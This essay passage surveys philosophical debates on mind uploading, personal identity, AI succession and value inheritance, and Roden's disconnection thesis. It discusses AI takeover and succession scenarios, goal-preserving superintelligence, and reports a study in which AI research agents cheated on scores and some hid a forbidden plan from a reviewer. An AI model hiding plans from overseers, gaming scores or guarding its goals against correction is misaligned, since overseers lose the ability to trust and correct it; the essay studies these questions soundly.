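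An upload could be conscious without being the same person as the original. Identical twins could have exactly the same kind of conscious states, and killing one would still be killing someone. So Chalmers gives a separate argument about identity. Suppose surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that work in the same way. After one month he is surely still Dave. If each month's Dave is the same person as the previous month's, then the Dave of month 100, who has no biological brain left, is the same person as the original.

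A critic could deny that identity survives every step. But the surgeons could make each step as small as one neuron, and the critic would then have to say that losing one neuron can kill a person, even though people lose neurons all the time. The critic could instead say that survival comes in degrees, and that Dave dies a little each month. Chalmers grants that this is possible, but then the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might be slowly killing everyone too.

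He completes his optimistic argument by speeding the process up, from years to hours, then minutes. It is hard to see why going faster should be fatal if each new part still works exactly like the old one. In the extreme case, the surgeons replace the whole brain at once. If this last step makes no difference either, a person could survive even an instant upload that destroyed the original brain.

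### The original who is still there

Chalmers's pessimistic argument starts from an upload that leaves the brain unharmed. A technician scans Dave and starts up a copy in a computer. There are now two conscious beings, whom Chalmers calls BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave still has Dave's body, and most people would say that he is Dave. DigiDave would then be someone else. But if DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave is alive, killing BioDave can hardly turn DigiDave into Dave. An upload that destroyed the brain would therefore kill Dave and leave a copy.

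One solution is to say that a person survives as whichever later being is the closest continuation. DigiDave would then be Dave only if BioDave were dead. This gives the answer the optimist wants, but it makes DigiDave's identity depend on what happens to somebody else. If BioDave died during the scan, the upload would be Dave, but if a nurse revived BioDave a minute later, it would not be. Another solution is to say that both are Dave, but they now have different thoughts and experiences, so it is hard to believe that they are one person.

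Chalmers thinks the optimist does best to treat the case as a division. He takes the idea from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined surgeons putting the two halves of one person's brain into two bodies. Parfit denied that the original person is identical to either of the two people who wake up, but he thought each of them preserved everything that matters in the original's survival. On this view Dave would survive as both BioDave and DigiDave, though this would not settle which of them owns his house.

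Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply to the optimistic argument is that the intermediate stages matter to survival. If a ship's planks are replaced one at a time, most people say it is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Perhaps a person likewise has to pass through the partly replaced stages to survive, and instant uploading skips them. Chalmers is unsure which side is right about destructive uploading. He leans towards optimism but would still hesitate to try it. He is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

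Philosophers as a group are no more certain. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers which asked about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Thirty-eight per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent that the person dies. Among those who think personal identity depends on psychology, 67 per cent favoured survival and 22 per cent death, while among those who think it depends on biology, 70 per cent favoured death and 12 per cent survival.

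Kurzweil's "You 2" is a weaker case of survival than DigiDave on either view, because its makers would have only the records that a person left behind. Chalmers calls this reconstructive uploading and thinks a superintelligence might reconstruct a person surprisingly well from videos, writings and brain scans. An optimist could compare the result to waking from a long coma. But if someone started You 2 while the original person was still alive, few people would think that person had moved into it.

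The gradual argument also proves less than Kurzweil needs, even if every step is sound. It depends on each new part doing exactly what the old part did, so Dave ends up with the same abilities, memories and faults in a different material. With faster hardware he might reach what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a human-like mind at higher speed. To become a different kind of mind, he would have to change how he thinks, and the new parts would then no longer work like the old ones. Chalmers addresses this briefly. He thinks he would survive if surgeons overhauled his mind one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage. His answer depends on whether that continuity is enough for survival.

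### Links and chains

Parfit gave the most careful account of this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two stages of a life are psychologically connected when there are direct links between them, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping an earlier belief or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit called it strong when there are at least half as many links as normally hold from one day to the next. Two stages are psychologically continuous when overlapping chains of strong connectedness join them, even if they have few direct links.

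Suppose that each year a person loses 10 per cent of her remaining links to her starting self, and that her links to every later self fade at the same rate. After n years, 0.9ⁿ of her links to any one of these selves remain.

| Years | Direct links to the starting self | Direct links to the self of one year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 7 | 48% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 90% |

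After seven years fewer than half of the links remain, so by Parfit's standard she is no longer strongly connected to the person she was. After fifty years she has almost no direct links to that person. But she is still fully continuous with that person, because each year's self is strongly connected to the one before, forming an unbroken chain.

Real lives are less regular than this. If a fifth of the links never faded, perhaps those of temperament and first language, about 20 per cent would remain after fifty years, and the share would stay there. The general result still holds for the links that do fade. Parfit thought that continuity and connectedness both matter but that connectedness matters more, so an unbroken chain could leave a person with rather little of what she wanted from survival.

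Vinge raised the same problem for immortals without using Parfit's terms. He argued that a mind of fixed capacity could not live forever, because after a few thousand years it would only repeat itself, like a tape on a loop. It would have to grow to go on living, and when it had become great enough and looked back, he asked, "what fellow-feeling can it have with the soul that it was originally?"

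The growing mind Vinge described need not lose anything. He said it would be everything the original was, "but so much vastly more". Suppose that a mind adds a tenth to its contents every year and forgets nothing. After fifty years it is 117 times its original size. Every link to the original remains, so there is no loss by Parfit's measure, but the original makes up less than 1 per cent of the whole. If Kurzweil's millionfold increase measured size in the same way, the human part would be one millionth. Perfect memory would not solve Vinge's problem, because the cause is dilution rather than forgetting.

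But dilution need not destroy fellow-feeling. A woman of sixty knows far more than she did at six, and she may still feel tenderly towards the child she was. How much she cares depends on her character and has little to do with the proportion of her memories that date from childhood. A vast mind might care about its human beginnings or find them dull, and Vinge gave no reason to be sure of either. Even an indifferent mind would have kept its human memories, so his objection weakens the comfort people might take in merging more than it supports an absolute break.

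In his 1971 paper "Personal Identity", Parfit imagined immortals whose psychological links fade in this way. He suggested that they would use "I" only for the part of their lives to which they were strongly connected, and speak of the rest as past and future selves. He also imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring, which is close to the merging and copying that Vinge expected. Parfit could describe all these beings largely without asking who was identical to whom.

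### Too much change

In *Artificial You* (2019), the American philosopher Susan Schneider argues that patternism fails in two ways. If having the right pattern were enough to be a certain person, two computers running the same upload would both be that person, but one person cannot be two. A patternist could also require the pattern to follow a continuous path through space and time, as people ordinarily do. But an upload from a scan would not meet this requirement, because the mind would have to jump from the skull to a computer somewhere else.

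Her second criticism concerns enhancement. Kurzweil says that people are their patterns but also recommends changing those patterns enormously. He therefore needs to say which changes a person can survive, and it is hard to draw that line without being arbitrary. Schneider warns in Fortune that "after too many changes, the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves might end their lives without knowing it.

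Parfit's followers can answer the first criticism by conceding that identity is lost but maintaining that the person survives, as in the case of the divided brain. The best answer to the second is that growing up also changes a pattern enormously. A man of forty shares few beliefs, skills or memories with the boy he was at four, yet we don't think the boy died, so a change is not fatal simply because it is large. Schneider can still reply that growing up happens in one living brain, and that the man's confidence that he survived is no evidence that an upload would, since a mere copy would be just as confident.

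On that last point her argument is stronger than Chalmers's. He expects that once people have friends and relatives with partly artificial brains who behave normally, the belief that the procedure kills will come to seem "faintly ridiculous". That is a good prediction about what people would believe, but the friends and relatives would behave the same way whether or not the original person had survived, so their behaviour could not show whether the procedure kills.

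The New Zealand philosopher Nicholas Agar is less concerned with whether the person survives. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he argues against radical enhancement, by which he means raising people's abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. He thinks that what is worth valuing depends partly on what kind of being one is, so a radically enhanced person could live on but lose touch with everything that had made her life good. For example, if a mother thought a million times faster than her son and could not slow down, reading him a bedtime story for ten minutes would feel to her like nineteen years.

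Bostrom's essay *Transhumanist Values* probably gives the best reply. It argues that some of the things people would value if they understood them may lie beyond what they can now experience or imagine. Children cannot appreciate most of what adults care about, and few adults wish they had stayed children. Agar can answer that adults judge this by adult standards, and that by her own standards the child would have lost something. Much would depend on the design of the enhancement. A mother who could return to her son's speed at bedtime, and still wanted to, would keep a good deal of what Agar fears she would lose.

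Agar also treats uploading as a bet, modelled on Pascal's wager about belief in God. The philosopher John Searle holds that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. If he is right, someone who uploads and destroys her brain is dead. Suppose death is worth 0 to her, staying biological 1, and a successful upload 10. She should take the bet only if she thinks the chance of success is above 10 per cent. If Agar is right that superhuman powers are worth much less to a human than they seem, and the upload is worth only 1.2, the chance has to be above 83 per cent. For someone with a week to live, staying biological is worth almost nothing, so a much smaller chance would be enough.

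Michael Hauskeller, a German philosopher, questions the assumptions behind mind uploading in his paper "My Brain, My Mind, and I" (2012). He sees little reason to suppose that an exact functional copy of a brain would have experiences like the original's, or any experiences at all, and even less to believe that the uploaded mind would be the same self. The first doubt is reasonable because every mind anyone has met so far belongs to a living body, and a computer simulation of a process does not necessarily reproduce its effects.

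Chalmers also uses the storm example, and adds that a simulated computer really is a computer. Some properties depend on the material and others on how the parts are organised, and he puts consciousness in the second group because of the neuron-by-neuron argument. He also says that nobody knows how neurons produce experience, so our ignorance of how silicon could do it is no special reason to doubt silicon. This is a fair reply to Hauskeller's first doubt but does not address the second, because Chalmers agrees that two beings with the same organisation can be different people.

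Alexander Chislenko, a contributor to Hanson's 1998 exchange, thought people should drop the idea of a static identity and think of themselves as processes. He admitted that changing something beyond recognition looks much like destroying it, even when every change is an improvement, and called this "death forward". But he considered the problem subjective and thought that seeing oneself as a process would solve it.

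This advice deals well with Schneider's demand for a line, because a process has no fixed list of features to lose. It also fits the fifty-year case in the table, where one process ran without interruption while almost every direct link disappeared. But the advice sets hardly any limit on what counts as continuing. A fire that spreads along a street is still one process after the first house has burned down. If each stage only has to grow out of the one before, the later stages need not begin in anyone's brain. A robot that people had built and taught could also continue the process, which is roughly what the roboticist Hans Moravec hoped for from humanity's machine descendants.

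## Continuity by descent: machines as heirs of human culture and values

In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) argued that human culture could continue even if human beings died out. He expected humanity to continue through its machines much as a family continues through its children, who are different people from their parents. He wrote of a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change, usurped by its own artificial progeny", but denied that this meant oblivion.

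Moravec starts from the fact that people inherit culture as well as genes. They keep this culture in their nervous systems, libraries and computers. Until now it has needed human bodies, because people had to read the books and build the tools. He thought machines would take over these jobs one after another. Once they could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA would "find itself out of a job". He saw this as an advantage for minds, because much of what a person has learned now dies with the body, even though the person's genes usually survive in children and relatives.

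Moravec called the change a new "genetic takeover", a phrase he borrowed from Cairns-Smith, whose speculation about crystals Vinge also used. The parallel is awkward for anyone who hopes for continuity, since the crystals left no obvious trace in living things. Moravec wrote that a world of thinking machines would differ from the living world as much as the living world differs from the lifeless chemistry before it.

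Vinge did not always assume that people would disappear. In 1998 he mentioned another of his scenarios, in which old-style humans keep the Earth and hard competition prevails everywhere else.

### Sutton's case for succession

The best-known defender of this view today is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His field is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In September 2025 he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

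1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to humans whom AI has augmented, is inevitable.

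The fourth step is the least secure, because the cleverest people seldom rule human societies. Power also comes from property, law and numbers. Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes a mechanism that would support Sutton. If a company's AI systems do almost everything better than people can, human managers only slow the company down, and competition pushes its owners to hand control to the AI systems. If this happened throughout the economy, people would lose control of it without anyone deciding that they should. A law requiring human control could stop the process, but it would have to apply nearly everywhere, and Sutton's first step gives a reason to doubt that it would. However, countries that disagreed about most things agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, so "inevitable" is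 too strong.

The four steps concern who will hold power, and they leave open whether the new rulers would be heirs or strangers. Sutton treats that question separately and says it is "our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as offspring or be horrified by them. He recommends celebrating, partly because people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and building one would be a success in that effort. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes his earlier remark that the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing.

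Patel answered that kinship settles very little, because Nazis were human and most people would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. He thought people should give AIs good values, as parents try to do with children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give, but he accepted that people could teach general principles. He added that any change should be voluntary. This condition is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession will happen whatever people decide, because such a succession cannot be voluntary for those who object.

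The comparison with children also needs more support than Sutton gives it. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) lists the bond between parents and children as only one of four partial analogies for relations between people and a superintelligence. The others are relations with animals, extraterrestrials and biologically enhanced humans. Someone who saw the machine as an extraterrestrial would expect much less loyalty from it.

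Others share Sutton's view. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests that such ideas will spread because AI's risks are painful to think about, and seeing replacement as heroic or inevitable brings relief. That may explain why people come to believe in succession, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

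In *Against Against Handover*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander objects that critics confuse succession with "handoverism", a milder view that he defends. Handoverism holds that people should put their own interests first but might serve them best by letting trustworthy AIs govern. In one of his examples, an honest and competent AI runs for president against four human politicians. Handoverism is not continuity by descent, because people survive and their interests still come first. But it would fail in the same way as succession if the AI had the wrong values.

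### Origin, culture and values

A successor might inherit its causal origin, its culture and knowledge, or its values from humanity, and it can have one of these without the others.

| Successor | Human origin | Human culture and knowledge | Human values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that people built but that learned only from its own experience | Yes | Little | Perhaps none |
| A machine that people built, which has read every book and wants only paperclips | Yes | Yes | No |
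| Aliens who study Earth's libraries after humanity has died out | No | Yes | Only if they adopt them |
| A robot that grows up in a family and comes to share its values | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 exchange, puts the most weight on where AIs come from. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, published on Overcoming Bias, he argues that AIs are literally our descendants. In the general theory of Darwinian selection, he says, a descendant is a later thing that an earlier thing caused and that resembles it in the relevant ways. He notes that DNA is only one means of producing descendants, and that human evolution has long depended mostly on culture. Because evolved creatures are indulgent towards descendants, even those that differ from them, while being wary of even similar rivals, he thinks people should be indulgent towards AIs.

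Hanson recognizes that the definition is broad. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks others in the same direction, those pebbles count as the person's descendants. He calls them poor ones because they share few features with the person and soon stop rolling. The descendants most worth indulging, he says, inherit more features, need more support, do less harm to other descendants and are more likely to spread. So even in his account, origin matters little in deciding which descendants to indulge. One reader replied that he had not explained why anyone should care about descendants in this sense, particularly if they drove the biological ones to extinction. The objection is fair, because a word's correct use in evolutionary theory does not create an obligation.

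*A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) shows that if two descendants of the same ancestor can swap places in a description without changing it, any rule that uses only that description must treat them alike, provided that whoever decides between them respects this symmetry. For example, a kind machine and a paperclip maximiser built by the same laboratory can swap places in a description that records only who built whom. A rule based on origin alone must therefore recognise both as heirs or neither. To tell them apart, people would have to look at what the machines had inherited.

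### Bostrom's argument from the creators' values

In his contribution to the 1998 exchange, Bostrom gave a reason to expect human values to carry over. His argument has four premises:

1. People will create the first superintelligences, or will become them, and can therefore influence what those minds value.
2. Unless its creators make a serious mistake, a superintelligence will have their values.
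3. It will not change its most fundamental values.
4. It will have the technology to make the world conform to them.

If all four are true, the world after the Singularity will express values that some humans held before it, which would make the new minds heirs in the fullest sense. Bostrom also drew forecasts from this argument.

Many people find the third premise surprising, because they expect a very clever mind to reject a silly goal. Bostrom answered that a tendency to revolt in favour of a worthier purpose is at most a law of human psychology. He imagined a superintelligence whose only purpose was to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. If it could rewrite itself to love poetry instead, it would decline, because it would judge the change by its present goal and a lover of poetry would build fewer benches.

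The premise is convincing for a single mind with one clear goal, but less certain for minds that copy themselves and merge. Sutton told Patel that an AI might send a copy of itself to study some distant subject and then absorb what the copy had learned. The returning information could contain viruses or hidden goals, which might "warp you and change you". A careful mind would guard against this, but error or attack could still change values it never chose to change.

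The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Bostrom thought the park-bench machine unlikely because it is hard to imagine why anybody would build one. That is a good reason to think nobody would build one deliberately, but somebody could still build one by mistake. The third premise makes such a mistake worse, because a mind given the wrong goal would protect it as firmly as it would have protected the right one.

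The values would also have to survive more than one transfer, since Moravec and Sutton both expect machines to design other machines. If each generation had a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake in passing the values on, and nobody ever corrected one, the values would have about a 37 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of surviving a hundred generations. If the chance of a mistake were 0.1 per cent, they would have about a 90 per cent chance. Later generations might be much better than people at avoiding such mistakes, but they would try only if they already cared about human values.

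Even a perfect transfer would preserve only the creators' values. If those creators were a few hundred people at one company, the machines would inherit human values that most people might not recognise as their own.

### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky, who in 1998 had put the Singularity before humanity, had by 2009 come to think that the serious mistake was what people should expect. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay that the website Read the Sequences reproduces, he argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless a goal system with a detailed, reliable inheritance from human morals shapes it. Getting most of the details right would not be enough. He gave three examples of minds that lack just one component of human value:

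- A mind without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time.
- A mind that valued good feelings but not what they are about might feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend, without doing either.
- A mind that did not value experience might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible.

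Elsewhere he has compared this to dialling a telephone number. Someone who gets nine of the ten digits right does not reach a person 90 per cent similar to the one they wanted.

Yudkowsky argued that an intelligent mind would not necessarily acquire the missing values just because they are useful. Boredom, for instance, makes people try new things, but he thought a mind could explore efficiently without it. A diner could try every dish in town once, find the best one and eat it at every meal for the rest of his life. Most people would hate this, but only because they want variety for its own sake, a desire Yudkowsky considered an accident of human evolution.

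Yudkowsky's argument makes a break in nature the default. Human values exist in human brains because of a particular history, and he saw nothing in intelligence that would produce them again. If builders did not transfer them completely, the machine would lack some or all of them, without any rebellion or malice. In 1998, Bostrom had treated inheritance as the normal result and a break as the result of error. Yudkowsky agreed that an advanced mind would keep its goals, but thought there were far more ways to specify those goals wrongly than rightly. Bostrom later shared much of this worry.

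The disagreement depends on whether the components of human value tend to be transferred together and whether losing any one of them would ruin the future. Suppose there are fifty components, every loss is ruinous, and a developer has a 95 per cent chance of transferring each component. If the chances are independent, the developer has only about an 8 per cent chance of transferring all fifty. If the components tend to come together, as they do when a child grows up in a family, that chance could be close to 95 per cent. The chance of avoiding ruin would also be higher if most losses were regrettable but not ruinous.

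Whether a loss of values is ruinous depends partly on how much power the mind that inherits them has. Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defines the value fragility thesis as a claim about what happens when slightly different values are "subject to extreme optimization". Children differ from their parents in what they value, and the world has not become worthless, partly because no child has been able to rearrange all the matter in it. The same reasoning might apply to differences between people. If tiny errors in values are fatal, a very good person with slightly unusual tastes and nearly unlimited power could be as dangerous to everyone else as a machine.

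*On the fragility of values*, an online post, suggests another limit, which is that a mind pursuing human values alongside something else may still produce a good world. Suppose a thousandth of the available matter would give people everything they want. If the mind would lose one unit of satisfaction from having fewer paperclips but gain ten from contented people, it will give up that matter. The example works only if the mind has the right idea of what people want. The post concludes that values are reasonably robust once fully spelled out but fragile while they are being defined, which leaves Yudkowsky's main difficulty unresolved.

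Fragility is still different from an absolute break. The mind without boredom that Yudkowsky imagines inherits "almost the whole specification of human value", yet the future it makes is worthless by human standards. He did not need successors to resemble people closely. He feared a dull future, and said he would be happy with a galaxy of strange beings who pursued pleasures he could not begin to understand, provided that the inheritance was intact.

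### Language models as cultural heirs

When Yudkowsky wrote, many people pictured an AI whose goals programmers would have to write by hand. Today's large language models instead learn to predict the next word in vast collections of text, most of it written by people, and their developers then train them further to behave as assistants.

Training on human writing makes Moravec's idea of a cultural heir partly literal. To continue a letter of condolence well, a model has to track what people say about grief, which memories comfort them and which remarks would be tactless. Its training text contains honesty, boredom and friendship in the combinations in which people write about them. If training transfers these together, the calculation that treats them as independent is too pessimistic. Hanson says AIs are now inheriting almost all the human culture they can, and that they will become able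 to inherit more.

However, knowing about a value is different from holding it. A historian can explain an inquisitor's motives without sharing them, and a good predictor of human text has to continue a fraudster's letter as convincingly as an honest one. Training on text alone is therefore strong evidence that a model has inherited human culture, but much weaker evidence that it has inherited any particular values.

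*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) argues that AI, lacking a central nervous system, can never feel fear, joy or love, and so can never develop a meaningful and lasting ethics. But Chalmers's replacement argument gives some reason to think that circuits could support experience, so the lack of a nervous system may not prevent feeling. Ethical conduct may not require feeling either, since a machine that felt nothing might still keep promises reliably. If the paper is right that AI cannot feel, however, a machine heir would resemble Yudkowsky's third mind, which achieves things that nobody enjoys.

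Later AIs may not learn from human text at all, and Sutton hopes they will not depend on it. He told Patel that AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself, improved on its predecessor AlphaGo because it did not use human knowledge. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) introduces a talk in which he describes AI moving beyond learning solely from human data. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he has since co-founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us".

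So the leading advocate of treating AIs as humanity's offspring wants them to learn as little as possible from humans. His agents would still be human creations and might pick up some human habits by living among people, but they would inherit less human culture than the language models he hopes to surpass. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, also expects the way AI works to change, but he draws a darker conclusion. In an interview with the podcaster Liron Shapira, *AI Genius Returns To Warn Of "Ruthless Sociopathic AI"*, he predicts that after this change, AI systems will no longer be as friendly as today's seem to be.

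*Eigenism* (2026) proposes that AIs should become heirs by joining human society. People would restrict the AIs' autonomy until the AIs had formed ties with the community, and individuals would count for more if they brought something irreplaceable to it. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* raised the case of copies of the language model Claude 3 Opus replacing every human being, and the proposal explains what is troubling about it. The copies would have read much of what humanity wrote, and they might be kind, but they would be interchangeable, and none would be anybody's daughter or oldest friend. A great deal of human culture would continue without the relationships that gave it much of its point.

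### Can developers set a model's values?

Bostrom's second premise is partly an engineering question, and researchers can now test a modest version of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, seeking power, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. Two of the three authors have ties to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they used.

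For each failure, five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the research literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model. Each attempt could use about half an hour on one graphics processor, and the search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. A method was disqualified if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

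The researchers measured how far each method closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. Going from 60 to 80 per cent on a test, for example, closes half the gap. For each failure, they took the geometric mean of the results from three to five tests. If a method closed 64 per cent of the gap on one test and 4 per cent on another, the ordinary average would be 34 per cent but the geometric mean only 16. If it closed none of the gap on one test, its score would be zero. This rule happens to have the form that Yudkowsky ascribes to value, because failure on one component cancels success on the rest.

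For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and mostly appeared in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods and the people could not, and because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

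The improvements were real but often partial. In comparison runs on the tendency to give in to users, the full system closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs as training material, which suggests that the models could already produce much of the better behaviour and that training made it more consistent. This is consistent with the idea that language models learn human norms from text, although their developers' earlier training could also explain it.

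In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had one AI help train a slightly more capable successor, much as Moravec imagined. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that raised the early version's alignment score to 65 per cent. The released version, which went through the full programme, scored 72 per cent.

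The agents were not wholly reliable teachers. A monitoring system confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a better score by chance, but eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The cheating still matters for inheritance, because a machine that hides its actions from its supervisors could also pass on something they did not intend.

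These experiments weaken the claim that developers have no influence over how their models behave. They do much less to address Yudkowsky's concern about the component that nobody had thought to list. All ten failures already had names and tests, and Chen and colleagues warn that other failures may have no test because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to attract attention. Good test scores are also only indirect evidence of what a model would do with great power. And the researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is the way Sutton wants humanity's heirs to learn.

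## A break without a human essence: Roden's disconnection thesis

In the British philosopher David Roden's account, a descendant of humanity becomes posthuman when technology enables it to live outside the human world, much as a new species forms when a population stops breeding with its parent population. People who hope to merge with machines, or to leave machines as heirs, look instead for something that posthumans would keep, such as a pattern of memories or a set of values. The separation Roden describes would be a real discontinuity, but it could take generations, and it would leave open what the posthumans were like.

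In *The Disconnection Thesis*, Roden (2013) starts from speculative posthumanism, the claim that descendants of present-day humans could stop being human through technical alteration. This claim is weaker than Vinge's because it doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Roden finds it plausible because natural selection has already produced new forms of life, including humans, and he sees nothing special about the present that would end such novelty. In *Disconnection at the Limit*, Roden (2018) calls it an "egregious mistake" to confuse his view with transhumanism. He claims only that posthumans could exist, not that they would be better than people.

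Roden writes of "alteration" because "enhancement" suggests that posthumans would have more of what people already have. Bostrom, for example, defines a posthuman as a being with at least one central capacity, such as health or cognition, far beyond what anyone can now reach without new technology. On that definition, a man who stayed healthy for 500 years would be posthuman even if his life were otherwise ordinary. Roden imagines a change that fits this definition badly, in which people link their brains through a technology that lets them share a rich kind of thinking without words. They would stop using language and might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, such as that snow is white. If so, they would have gained one capacity and lost another, and it would be hard to say whether they were better off.

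### Narrow and wide humanity

Roden uses "human" in two senses. The narrow sense covers members of the species *Homo sapiens*. The wide sense covers anything that belongs to what he calls the Wide Human, the system of interdependent people, institutions, languages and technologies.

He gives two reasons for thinking about the whole system. First, technology helped shape the human species. Dairy farming began about 10,000 years ago and favoured people whose genes let them digest milk as adults. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon thinks that early symbols likewise favoured brains that were good at learning language. Second, people and their tools still depend on each other. A city would stop working without people, and people can multiply very large numbers only because they have learned a written number system and a routine for using it.

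In Roden's terms, something is a wide human if it depends on this system to keep functioning and makes some contribution to it. A toothbrush and a pet pig therefore both qualify. A toothbrush is part of the human system in the way that a kidney is part of an animal without being an animal, and Roden is not suggesting that it has human rights or feelings.

Posthumans would come from this system, and perhaps not from anyone's children, so Roden needs a notion of descent that is wider than the biological one. He defines it recursively, which means that one rule picks out the first generation and another picks out each later generation from the one before. A wide human descendant is the result of a technically mediated process whose cause is either:

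1. a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or both; or
2. an existing wide human descendant.

Suppose a laboratory builds an AI, which designs a better one, which designs a third. The first AI is a wide human descendant because a part of the Wide Human caused it, and each later AI is one because a descendant caused it. The chain can continue forever. Like Hanson's definition of descendants, Roden's does not require later members to resemble earlier ones.

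### The condition for being posthuman

The disconnection thesis states when such a descendant is posthuman. It must meet one of two conditions:

1. It has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration.
2. It is a wide descendant of a being that did so.

Roden needs the condition about later generations because a machine born in an independent colony would never have belonged to the Wide Human, so it could not have left. He calls beings that leave "feral", meaning they can function and reproduce outside the human network. He says no part of the Wide Human has become feral so far, despite upheavals as great as the move from hunting and gathering to settled life.

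Four cases show where the definition draws the line.

| Case | Does it need the Wide Human? | Is it posthuman? |
|---|---|---|
| A pet pig | Yes, for food and shelter | No |
| A mobile phone in use | Yes, for power, repairs and a network | No |
| An upload running on human servers | Yes, for electricity and hardware | No |
| Machines that mine, build and repair everything they need | No | Yes |

The long-lived shopkeeper would also remain human, since he needs customers and suppliers. Intelligence doesn't affect who counts as human in any of these cases. The upload could be a million times cleverer than anyone alive and still belong to the Wide Human, while the independent machines would be posthuman even if they were no cleverer than foxes. Vinge's superintelligence could therefore arrive without Roden's disconnection, and vice versa.

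Disconnection could also be gradual. Roden compares a shared way of thinking to the barriers that keep species apart. People who no longer thought in sentences and people who still did might be unable to take part in each other's societies. The two groups could drift apart over many lifetimes, and some of the new thinkers might keep a vestigial ability to hold a conversation. In such a case there would be no break in pace and no particular day on which posthumanity began.

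### Why Roden does without an essence

An essential property of a kind is one that every member must have. If rationality is essential to humans, for example, then nothing without reason is human. A human essence would make posthumans easy to define as descendants of humans who had lost part of it. If every human must be a moral person who can deliberate and choose how to live, then one way to become posthuman would be to lose that ability, and people could reject this change in advance without knowing anything else about the result.

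The disconnection thesis is compatible with a human essence but does not require one. Roden also doubts that essences exist. Scientists explain the origins of organisms, technologies and societies by describing how particular things affected one another, and he finds that the best of these explanations do not involve essences. He borrows the philosopher Manuel DeLanda's term "flat ontology" for a world that contains only individuals, which differ in size and duration but not in status.

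On this view, a species is a large, scattered individual. A tiger belongs to its species through its connections with the other parts, somewhat as a cell belongs to a body. A tiger born without stripes is therefore still a tiger. The Wide Human is also an individual, though its parts include laws and machines as well as organisms. Something stops being human when it stops being part of the Wide Human.

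Nicholas Agar, a critic of radical enhancement, had already tried to define posthumans without appealing to a human essence. He used the biologist Ernst Mayr's idea that a species is a population whose members breed with one another and not with outsiders. On this definition, enhancement would produce posthumans only if it prevented some people from having children with the rest. Roden objects that this barrier would matter much less if engineers routinely moved genes between species. The test also doesn't apply to things that do not reproduce sexually, so it excludes uploads and AI systems.

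Agar's test gives strange results even among people. If a change to one group's chromosomes left its members unable to have children with another group, his test would classify the altered group as posthuman, even if the two groups shared schools, jobs and a language. Roden's test would classify both groups as human, which seems the better answer.

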